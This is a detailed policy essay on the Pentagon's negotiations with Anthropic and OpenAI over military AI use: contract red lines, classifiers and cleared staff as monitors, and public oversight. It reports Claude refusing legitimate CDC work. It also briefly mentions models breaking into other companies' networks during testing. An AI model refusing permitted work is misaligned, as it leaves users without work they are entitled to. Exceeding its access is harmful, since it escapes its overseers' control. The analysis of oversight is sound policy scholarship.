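Anthropic first described these exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, an undated announcement from around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of possible military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained.

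Anthropic's public help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March 2026, has nearly the same wording but adds domestic surveillance to the list of bans that still apply. Both texts cover only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the levels Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's risks.

The Department had wider permissions than either text describes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy its platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as of January 2026. The Department's version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The help page therefore seems to describe Anthropic's starting point for negotiations.

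Anthropic also changed the model, because a permission in a contract is of little use if the model still refuses the request. A model trained for the public may refuse to work with a document marked secret, since a member of the public shouldn't have one. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a blog post that summarises sworn statements by Anthropic staff, describes how employees with security clearances fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet for the classified environment. Anthropic later developed Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense.

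The Department began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025, about three months before the public announcement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected agencies to use it for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning.

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control, which the Internet Governance Project cited as a reason to worry about Claude, came from the ordinary commercial model. The court found that once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government to fix it. The refusals show that Claude's training can obstruct legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov does so.

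### The last drafts

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic that it had to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" to join GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It rejected the wording the Department proposed in late February as too easy to set aside.

The talks continued after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures against the company. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reproduces a 4 March email in which Michael told Amodei that "we are very close here". Michael had agreed to remove the word "unlawful" from a section on bulk collection, which restored Anthropic's draft from the previous night. The word mattered because a ban on *unlawful* bulk collection would have banned nothing new.

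Michael still wanted one change, which was to replace Anthropic's "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". Anthropic's phrase would probably have required the Department to point to a law that allowed the collection, while Michael's would have required only that the collection break no law. For purchased data, which the law hardly regulates, the wording could determine whether the contract allowed the collection. Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation the same day.

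Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* gives an earlier example of how one word can narrow a prohibition. OpenAI's usage policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may not cover authorised monitoring. Anthropic's restriction on domestic surveillance had fewer such exceptions.

### Whether Anthropic wanted to approve operations

Michael accused Anthropic of wanting more than two prohibitions. In the 2 March memorandum justifying the designation, he wrote that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied this in a sworn declaration. According to the blog post's summary, she said that Anthropic had never expressed interest in such a role and had offered a clause to rule it out. Under that clause, the licence did not give Anthropic "any right to control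 or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Anthropic was apparently willing to give up a veto in almost the same words that Google's agreement reportedly contains.

Michael replied on social media that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of the four months of negotiations. He said 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack. In a 24 March declaration, Michael based the phrase "approval role" on his claim that the Department would have had to call Anthropic for each exception. He dated this to a meeting on 4 December 2025.

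The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. That finding supports Heck, but the court relied largely on Anthropic's evidence, which the government had not rebutted. An appeals court also later sided with the Department over a separate designation.

Even in Michael's account, Anthropic did not ask to review operations in general. But if a contract bans a use and the supplier grants exceptions on request, the supplier decides those cases. Anthropic could avoid this by writing the exceptions in advance, as it says it did for missile defence, or by granting none. The grey areas that worry the Department would remain, and the two sides might dispute what a clause means, but the Department would not have to call Anthropic for permission.

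### Battlefield management and weapons development

Anthropic has consistently said that it sought to restrict only two uses, as WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) reported in March. Michael describes much broader restrictions. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms say "you can't use our software for battlefield management applications" and forbid weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the Department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

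He had made a similar claim in August. In NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, he recalls that about six months into his job he read bans on battlefield management and missile defence in the contract, then called Anthropic in to change them.

The available texts support part of this:

| Use | Anthropic's public exceptions page, 16 March 2026 | The Department's policy in January 2026, as the court describes it |
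|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations barred | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use barred | Lethal autonomous warfare barred |
| Battlefield management | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Domestic surveillance barred | Mass surveillance of Americans barred |

The public page still bans "the design or use of weapons", so Michael is right about weapons development as far as that page goes. The ban could affect a defence contractor that buys Claude on ordinary terms. The page doesn't name battlefield management, though a ban on the use of weapons might cover some of it. The older contract, which Michael says had 25 pages of prohibitions, may well name it.

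But in his own memorandum, he complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, apparently the Maduro raid, that was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" of its contract with the prime contractor. If he was right, those terms can't have kept Claude out of military operations altogether, though they may have differed from the Department's own terms.

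Most of the disagreement comes from the two sides describing different documents. Michael is describing restrictions he found in Anthropic's terms, while Anthropic is describing the ones it refused to give up when negotiating the new contract. "Only two" is accurate for Anthropic's final negotiating position, as the court's account confirms, but it doesn't cover everything Anthropic's terms have ever barred. The new contract fell through, so it never replaced the old terms.

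Michael omits that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions by the time the Department designated it a risk, and that the clause the Department wanted would also have covered contractors and subcontractors. His complaint about weapons developers is a fair reading of the public policy, but it's a poor explanation of why the talks failed.

### What a ban achieves when Anthropic cannot see the use

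Anthropic can't directly see what the Department does with Claude on a classified network. The court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" that the company can't enforce technically. Amodei would presumably know no more about a breach of either prohibition than he did about the airstrike on the Iranian school.

Anthropic's first safeguard is its choice of customer. According to its help page, before Anthropic relaxes its policy for an agency, it considers the agency's legal authorities, safeguards against misuse and mistakes, willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and degree of independent and democratic oversight. Anthropic is relying on others to watch the agency in its place. That assurance is weak in the Department's case, because even Senator Warren has struggled to get the text of the Department's AI contracts.

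The prohibitions also work as a warning from the manufacturer. The usage policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", and a commander who reads that in a contract has a reason not to rely on Claude to choose targets. The warning can work without Anthropic monitoring the customer, because the commander doesn't want the weapon to fail either. It works much less well for domestic surveillance, because Claude might do exactly what the agency wants.

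Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product" that puts troops and civilians at risk. In sworn evidence, the company said that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. A company can reasonably refuse to agree to something it can't prevent, but its refusal doesn't help a person whose records an agency has already analysed.

The Department's behaviour is probably the best evidence that the contract's wording matters. It negotiated for months over two prohibitions that Anthropic could not enforce, and at the end Michael was still asking to change a preposition. Government lawyers read contracts before they approve a use, and a named ban gives lawyers, inspectors and employees with clearances something definite to compare with what is happening. Under "any lawful use", the same people would have to consult a legal opinion that may be secret. A named ban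 helps only if someone inside the government notices a breach and is willing to act on it.

In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement with the Department as "safety theater".

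## OpenAI's view: safeguards that the developer runs itself

OpenAI thinks a usage policy alone is weak protection, and that a developer does better to control the model and how the military gets access to it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced an agreement for classified networks late on 27 February, hours after Trump had turned against Anthropic. OpenAI explained its reasoning the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It had accepted "all lawful purposes" but named three red lines: the Department would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

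### Controlling the model instead of the customer

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made the argument most plainly in a LinkedIn post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). By her account, the Department did not mind how OpenAI built its model or what the model refused, as long as the company didn't use a policy to govern operations. OpenAI could therefore concede on the policy and keep its limits in the model. Mulligan added that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway."

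There is a good argument for this view, because a contract clause can be enforced only after someone notices a breach, whereas a refusal or a blocked request takes effect immediately, even if nobody is monitoring. A refusal also doesn't depend on what the law allows. If the Department's lawyers decided that some new kind of surveillance was legal, "all lawful purposes" would permit it, but the model might still decline to help. Commanders also wouldn't have to call OpenAI for an exception, which is what Michael complained about with Anthropic.

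OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It wrote that other laboratories had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. This is partly true of Anthropic's arrangement with Claude Gov.

But Mulligan's account of the Department's attitude is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Michael worried about refusals during operations, and OpenAI says the Department's draft contract asked for "minimal refusal rates". Mulligan may have been describing only where the talks ended. If the Department cares about refusals, it will probably keep asking for fewer of them, and OpenAI's limits will last only as long as the company rejects those requests.

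### The parts of the agreement

The agreement covers only cloud deployment, so the model runs in a data centre and OpenAI does not supply copies for edge devices such as drones. OpenAI wants to keep its models out of weapons and to keep requests passing through computers where its other safeguards run. A copy on a drone could work without a connection, and OpenAI would have no practical way to check its requests or withdraw it. Cloud delivery does little against mass surveillance, which involves so much data that it would run in a cloud anyway, as an unnamed source told The Verge. Consistent with this, OpenAI cites cloud delivery among its reasons for confidence about autonomous weapons, but not when explaining why its models can't conduct mass surveillance.

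OpenAI runs its safety stack around the model, including classifiers to catch prohibited requests that the model would otherwise answer, such as a request to compile profiles of thousands of Americans. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack. The Department therefore shouldn't be able to order a filter switched off, and OpenAI can add filters as it learns about new kinds of misuse. On an air-gapped network, new filters arrive only with the next transfer.

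OpenAI also promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Trained refusals could still work if a classifier missed a request or was badly configured. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A model for military planners probably can't keep every refusal of that kind, and OpenAI's promise doesn't specify which refusals will remain.

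According to The Intercept, the amended contract lets OpenAI send engineers with security clearances to combatant commands (the headquarters that run US military operations) and to "theatre components". These engineers help people use the system, and they are also a safeguard because they can see what a command is building and object before it is finished. Someone in OpenAI's offices would know nothing about it. However, an engineer whose job is to make the system useful may be reluctant to object. Secrecy rules could also stop the engineer from reporting concerns to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract, if those executives lack the right clearance.

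OpenAI describes a separate role for cleared safety and alignment researchers, who will be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. It has not claimed that they will approve each request, as a human in the loop usually approves each action in debates about weapons, and the Department would be very unlikely to agree to that. The researchers more likely study failures and adjust the safeguards, which would help if safeguards later weaken because users find ways around them or a new model behaves differently. OpenAI hasn't said how many researchers there are, which exchanges they can read, or whether they can stop a use they think crosses a red line.

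### The additions of 2 March

ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 per cent within days of the announcement, and Altman admitted that the rollout had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The ban expressly covers surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers, the gap in the law that worried Amodei. The Department was still arguing with Anthropic over similar wording two days later. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned anyway on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got."

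OpenAI also reported that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. Any work for them would need a new agreement. This exclusion could be a substantial protection, because the NSA intercepts communications on a huge scale. But the two clauses OpenAI published that day don't contain it, so it is unclear whether it is part of the contract or a separate assurance.

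The exclusion also applies to agencies, not to intelligence work as such. Military commands have their own intelligence staff, and the contract has a paragraph on how private information must be handled in "intelligence activities". An analyst at a combatant command could presumably use the model for work that an NSA analyst could not.

OpenAI does not seem to object to intelligence customers in principle. In June 2025 Mulligan said that one of her four projects involved the intelligence community, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement with a US intelligence agency by late November 2026. The journalist Jack Poulson reported a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" with US Cyber Command. The contract wouldn't breach the exclusion, because Cyber Command is a military command, but Cyber Command has long shared a commander with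 the NSA. The NSA also runs voluntary tests of AI models before release, under an executive order of 2 June described in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing a model is different from using it to analyse intercepted messages, so OpenAI's taking part would not show that the exclusion had ended.

According to the March update, the Department also planned a working group that would bring together leaders of AI laboratories, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI called it a forum for dialogue and did not claim that the group would have any power over how the military uses the models. The company's July and August posts on national-security policy don't mention the group.

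### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for national-security and law-enforcement work. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), they apply to its existing work with the Department. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, helped run the process behind them, which included listening sessions with employees. OpenAI says the February restrictions are consistent with the principles, but the principles are more detailed and in places looser than the restrictions.

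| Subject | Red line of February 2026 | Principles of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis or monitoring; no retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights |
| Force | No directing of autonomous weapons | No use of force without "appropriate human judgment"; targeting allowed under "heightened scrutiny" |
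| Decisions about people | No high-stakes automated decisions | No automated decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety |

The principles on surveillance protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors, whom the March clause may not cover. But they don't mention purchased data, and a ban on "unauthorized" collection does little to limit collection that the law already authorises. The March clause therefore still matters for the Department, and another agency's contract might not have a similar clause.

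The change on weapons is larger. In February OpenAI wrote that its technology would not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The principles instead rule out systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by humans. A weapon that searched for and attacked one type of vehicle, within an area and period that a commander had chosen, might satisfy them. OpenAI wrote that appropriate judgment doesn't require a human to decide on every action the system takes, but that people must make informed decisions about the conditions of its use.

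OpenAI says it will apply the principles case by case and build up precedents, as a common-law court does. It will share those precedents with its staff as far as secrecy allows, and may suspend or end a partnership that persistently conflicts with the principles. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, because it thinks elected institutions should answer most of these questions. Michael makes a similar argument, but OpenAI keeps its own restrictions while Congress decides.

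### The claim of independent verification

In February OpenAI wrote that its deployment would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This is its most ambitious claim for the agreement, since it would give OpenAI an ability to verify that Anthropic lacks. OpenAI said this would include running and updating classifiers, and it expects its cleared staff to provide further assurance.

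OpenAI has published very little to support the claim. In its posts and principles from February to August, it does not describe which records the classifiers produce on a classified network, who reads them, or whether findings can reach employees who lack a clearance. It also does not report any audit or test of the arrangement. The contract's redacted "System Oversight" section may cover some of this. Even with good records, an absence of alerts could mean either that nobody had crossed a red line or that the classifiers had missed a violation.

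OpenAI's later statements are more modest. In July it accepted that it may work in sensitive settings where "our visibility may appropriately be limited". The principles call for government officials to oversee high-risk uses, with additional tools such as audit logs and misuse classifiers "where the risk warrants". They also commit OpenAI to deploying powerful systems only where an appropriate person or institution can meaningfully oversee them. This is a stronger condition than a usage policy alone, but OpenAI could meet it without seeing how its models are used.

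OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". It offered public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that would let these bodies' reviewers examine a model's inputs, its outputs and the other software it used. The reviewers would keep the evidence and only authorised officials would see the findings, so OpenAI might never learn of a breach of its red lines that these tools revealed.

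The August post doesn't strictly contradict the February one, because checking one's own product is different from overseeing a government. In practice, though, the two tasks overlap. To know whether a person exercised judgment over a strike, OpenAI would need information about the military operation itself, including what the officers did after the model answered.

### Whether autonomous weapons need a model on board

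OpenAI argues that models provided under its cloud agreement can't power fully autonomous weapons because that "would require edge deployment". It doesn't explain why, but presumably its reasoning is that such a weapon has to find and attack targets with no human help, and can't rely on a distant data centre because the enemy may jam its connection or a reply may come too late. The model must therefore run on the weapon itself, and OpenAI doesn't put its models there.

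This argument is a good one for a drone that has to fight with no connection, but it doesn't cover all autonomous weapons. The US military has flown armed drones by satellite from other continents for years, and a program in a data centre could in principle send the same kind of commands. A gun that defends a base could be connected to the data centre by cable, which would avoid jamming. Delay would still make a large language model a poor choice for many of these jobs, but that is a limit of current technology and could change.

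The more important objection is that much of the work in the kill chain, the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it, happens before launch. The Verge's source said that large algorithms in the cloud, rather than on the weapon, do much of the identification, tracking and analysis. The source is anonymous, but there is other evidence that models on military networks already do some of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran for tasks including "target identification".

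Suppose an OpenAI model in the cloud reads a night's surveillance reports, lists 200 vehicles, ranks them and assigns a drone to each. An officer approves the list in ten minutes, which is three seconds per vehicle. The drones then take off and use another company's software to recognise and hit the listed vehicles. OpenAI's model has run only in the data centre, and a human has approved every target. But if the model mistook a bus for a troop carrier, the people on the bus would probably die. The same model could also have helped to write the drones' software.

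OpenAI's first reply is that it relies not only on cloud delivery but also on its safety stack, the contract, existing law and its cleared staff. It says it is "confident" that the Department can't use its models to power autonomous weapons. Its second reply is in the July principles, where it accepts that its models may help with targeting. Reviewers are to consider how large a part a system plays in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. The principle Altman announced on the night of the deal already allowed for this. It was "human responsibility for the use of force", as quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Signs Deal With Pentagon Hours After Trump Slammed Anthropic* (2026), and a commander can be responsible even for a weapon that picks its own targets.

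OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore depends mostly on human judgment, and less on cloud delivery than the February post suggested. The standard for that judgment is reasonable. OpenAI wrote that it must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warned that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. The officer with three seconds per vehicle would probably fail that test, but nobody can apply it without knowing about the three seconds. If OpenAI's engineers helped to build the targeting system, they might know. If the officer worked in an integrator's software and sent the model only a request to rank some vehicles, the approval times would be in the integrator's records, and OpenAI's classifiers would receive only the request and the answer.

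## The critics' view: limits that outsiders cannot check

Some critics would not rely on either the Department or the companies, because outsiders cannot check what they say about the arrangement. OpenAI published only extracts of its agreement. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, an OpenAI spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements. The outlet concluded that OpenAI was asking people to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth to do the right thing.

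These critics disagree about who should set the limits. Senator Warren and several civil-liberties groups want Congress, the courts and independent overseers to set them, but they think a company's red lines are useful while the law is weak. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to companies setting such limits at all.

### How much "lawful" can cover

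The most detailed argument against relying on existing law is in a brief attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Two non-profit groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, filed it on 16 March to support Anthropic in the appeals court in Washington. The brief deals only with surveillance.

The groups begin with a legal gap that lets agencies buy data. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, an agency needs a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain records from a phone or internet company. The act doesn't cover data brokers, so an agency can buy information it would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Department's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed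 only internal approval to search the data. Military customers also bought location data that the company X-Mode had gathered through ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app.

The Department's own rules add few limits. Its 2016 manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a Department function requires it. The Department counts anything the public can buy as publicly available.

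The groups argue that the government reads ambiguous laws in its own favour. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's past phone locations. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the ruling "narrow" and said it didn't address purchases of such data. Earlier, the NSA had spent nearly a decade collecting records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. It cited a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials had secretly decided that all the records were relevant because a small fraction might later prove useful.

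Secrecy makes such legal interpretations hard to challenge. Government lawyers privately approved StellarWind, the warrantless wiretapping programme that the NSA began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People rarely learn that an agency has watched them, so when they sue, the government argues that they can't show it happened. Even if they can, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

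This history is the best reason to doubt that "any lawful use" is much of a limit. It is also a reason to doubt company red lines written in legal terms, such as the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, which Warren criticised. Still, the phone-records case shows that legislation can work, since Congress ended that bulk programme in 2015. But Congress acted after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked the programme's existence, and the critics want a system that doesn't depend on leaks.

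The brief includes less about how the Department uses language models today. It documents data purchases, older surveillance programmes and other agencies' AI tools, but doesn't show that the Department has run Claude or ChatGPT over purchased records about Americans. If the Department were doing this on a classified network, outsiders would probably have no evidence of it.

The ACLU and CDT praise Anthropic's commitment to limits, but they don't treat the company as a reliable safeguard. They point to a report that Anthropic had not objected to its tools being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include the communications of Americans in contact with a foreign target. The groups say this raises questions about how Anthropic defines mass domestic surveillance.

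The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues that military AI has been too opaque for the public or legislators to examine properly. A letter to Hegseth, released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) on the day of Anthropic's deadline, calls the Department's threats against the company "a chilling abuse of government power".

### Khlaaf's objection to company limits

Like Michael, Khlaaf starts from the premise that decisions about the conduct of war belong to the state. But while Michael would leave those decisions to the Department, subject to existing law, Khlaaf wants someone independent to test the models. She thinks neither the companies nor the Department has done enough to show that the models are fit for military use.

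In their contracts, the four developers promised the Department "risk forecasting" exercises to predict dangers from future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far contained little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She called self-reported risk a conflict of interest. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help build guardrails when both had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

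She had described her alternative in summer 2025, in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment to back up the manufacturer's claims. An assessor would check that the system is fit for its purpose and that nobody has compromised any part of it. She thought the commercial models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds.

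One of Khlaaf's examples was Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt. She argued that a company that can push a model towards a view in this way has "far too much control over our military systems". Her concern was the control itself, so it would apply equally to a change that made a model more cautious.

Khlaaf's position has a practical difficulty. Training determines, deliberately or by accident, which requests a model will decline, so somebody has to choose. If the company shouldn't choose, the obvious alternative is the customer, but then the Department would be writing the limits on its own conduct. Her argument therefore seems to require a public body separate from the commanders who use the model. The civil-liberties groups need something similar, since a statute does little if nobody can check compliance.

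The disagreement matters more until the law improves. The civil-liberties groups would rather have Anthropic's two prohibitions than go without them, at least until then. Khlaaf's argument implies that the prohibitions are another wartime decision that a private company has no standing to make, even if she would welcome the same rules from a legislature.

Her argument is more persuasive about who ought to decide than about what a developer should do when it is about to sign a contract, because a developer that sets no limits is still making a decision that favours the Department.

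### The contract release of September 2026

In September The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers that it had sued for with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers cover the four July 2025 awards and later amendments.

They are probably the best outside evidence so far of what the companies agreed to do. All four companies promised prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decision-making. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

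The contracts describe the companies and the Department refining models together for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military AI, said this close cooperation cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set. She is right that the companies did much more than sell software. But the phrase "autonomous systems" doesn't show that any company helped with a use it had promised to refuse. The term could include an unarmed supply drone, and Anthropic has never opposed all autonomy in weapons.

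The papers are much less informative about limits. As the project grew, amendments added to the list of what the Department was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment.

This section might contain the arrangements behind OpenAI's claim that it can independently verify its red lines, or equally it might describe how the Department supervises its own system, with no role for OpenAI. The heading fits both, so the release neither supports nor undermines the claim.

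None of the papers released for xAI or Google has an oversight section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Other public records contain even less information. According to HigherGov, which republishes procurement data, the Department extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to 15 June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The Department had announced the agreement as worth $200 million, and it is unclear why the figures differ by a factor of about 100. The entry would not show whether the model may be used to choose targets.

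Requests for documents have often led to lawsuits or redacted pages. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the ACLU sued the NSA, the Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' civil liberties. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory spent more than $100,000 on a generative AI project and answered a request for documents about it with pages of redactions.

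### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released document, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, caused a dispute of its own. This version expanded the original prototype agreement and required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national-security problems. It defined these as models designed for national-security use that "have minimal refusal rates".

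The Intercept had good reason to think this was the signed contract. It had requested final documents and excluded drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case said it was.

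Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft, though he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain fully how officials had mistakenly released and confirmed it, and said he would look into sharing the correct version, but then stopped replying.

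Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language, while a Department spokesman denied only that the language was in any "active" contract.

The spokesman's wording leaves open the possibility of an earlier contract that was later replaced, which Evans also denies. Evans's account is plausible, since a draft and the signed version could carry the same number. The government has also said it will hand over the correct document in a lawsuit, which could expose a false denial. But neither OpenAI nor the Department has published the signed text, which would settle the question.

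No corrected version appears to have become public by the end of November 2026. TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI that doesn't like*, published on 13 September, repeated both denials and reported no new document.

Even the signed P00003 might not show OpenAI's current obligations. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it. P00003 also predates OpenAI's public red lines by about three weeks, so the company could have accepted a term in early February and removed it later, though Evans says it never accepted this particular term.

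It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but a refusal rate depends on which requests are counted. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 1,000 secret reports and it declines 200 because they are marked secret. Cutting that number to zero would fix a fault without removing a useful safeguard. But if 50 of the 1,000 requests were to compile files on American protesters, a refusal rate near zero would be alarming. The released text doesn't specify which requests the Department meant.

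Both OpenAI and The Intercept accept that the Department asked for the language, which is the most useful thing the document establishes.

### Warren's letters

Warren has tried to get the same information through Congress. On 23 March Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms the Department had offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, and for an explanation of how they differed. She asked whether the Department uses AI to select targets at any stage, and how it checks that the resulting information is accurate. She also asked whether it runs AI over bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought, and whether OpenAI's contract allows surveillance that picks up Americans incidentally. She gave him until 6 April to reply.

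Senator Warren sent Altman a letter the same day, with the same deadline. She told him that nothing in the agreement stopped the Department from using OpenAI's tools in weapons "in a manner that threatens civilians" (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026).

In her July letter, Warren repeated her questions about autonomous weapons and surveillance almost word for word, so her March letter to Hegseth had evidently produced little. She also asked what safeguards the Department had agreed to with each of the eight suppliers announced in May, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February, and what tests the Department runs to compare different companies' models for the same task.

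It is unclear whether Hegseth answered the July letter, or whether Altman answered the one sent to him. Warren asked for unclassified replies as far as practicable. A classified reply might satisfy her, but she could not share it with the public.

The most useful questions in the letters are about testing and target selection. The full contracts would show what the Department is allowed to do, but not what it does. If the Department said that it uses a model to rank targets and described how officers check the ranking, outsiders could begin to assess whether officers exercise the human judgment that OpenAI and the Department both promise.

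### What the Department has said about vetting the models

The Department has been vague in public about testing AI models. In summer 2025, DefenseScoop asked whether the Department had checked the four companies' models before awarding the contracts. An official replied that it was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would assess the models' risks as part of the prototype work, but declined to elaborate.

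Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought this was a poor answer. In that job he had kept sensitive details from reporters, but he believed he owed the public an account of how his staff tested AI. He said the official could simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. He thought that for operational use, the Department needs both the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests.

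The Department tested each Claude model before approving it, but outsiders don't know what the tests measured, what result counted as a pass, or whether any test concerned the red lines. A test of whether a model summarises intelligence correctly wouldn't show whether it would help monitor Americans.

Khlaaf pointed out that the Department had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons and equipment. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth then called for spending less time on evaluating, certifying and authorising AI systems, according to a law firm's summary on LexBlog. The Department has published nothing that would let an outsider tell whether it is cutting paperwork or tests, though faster approval can be sensible when the old process wastes months.

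Warren says checks after the fact have weakened too. She accused Hegseth of gutting the offices that work to prevent and investigate civilian casualties, including a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and a team at Central Command. Such an office could be the first to notice that an AI system had misidentified a target, because it would start from the people killed and work back to the cause.

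### Who is allowed to look

Several bodies outside the chain of command can examine classified work. The Department's inspector general has cleared staff and can audit its programmes and contracts. To protect national security, the defence secretary may stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also has cleared staff and broad access to the Department's records, though it has less access to intelligence activities.

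The armed services and intelligence committees of Congress receive classified briefings and can issue subpoenas. Members don't need a clearance, though their aides do. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, but her party was in the minority when she wrote both letters.

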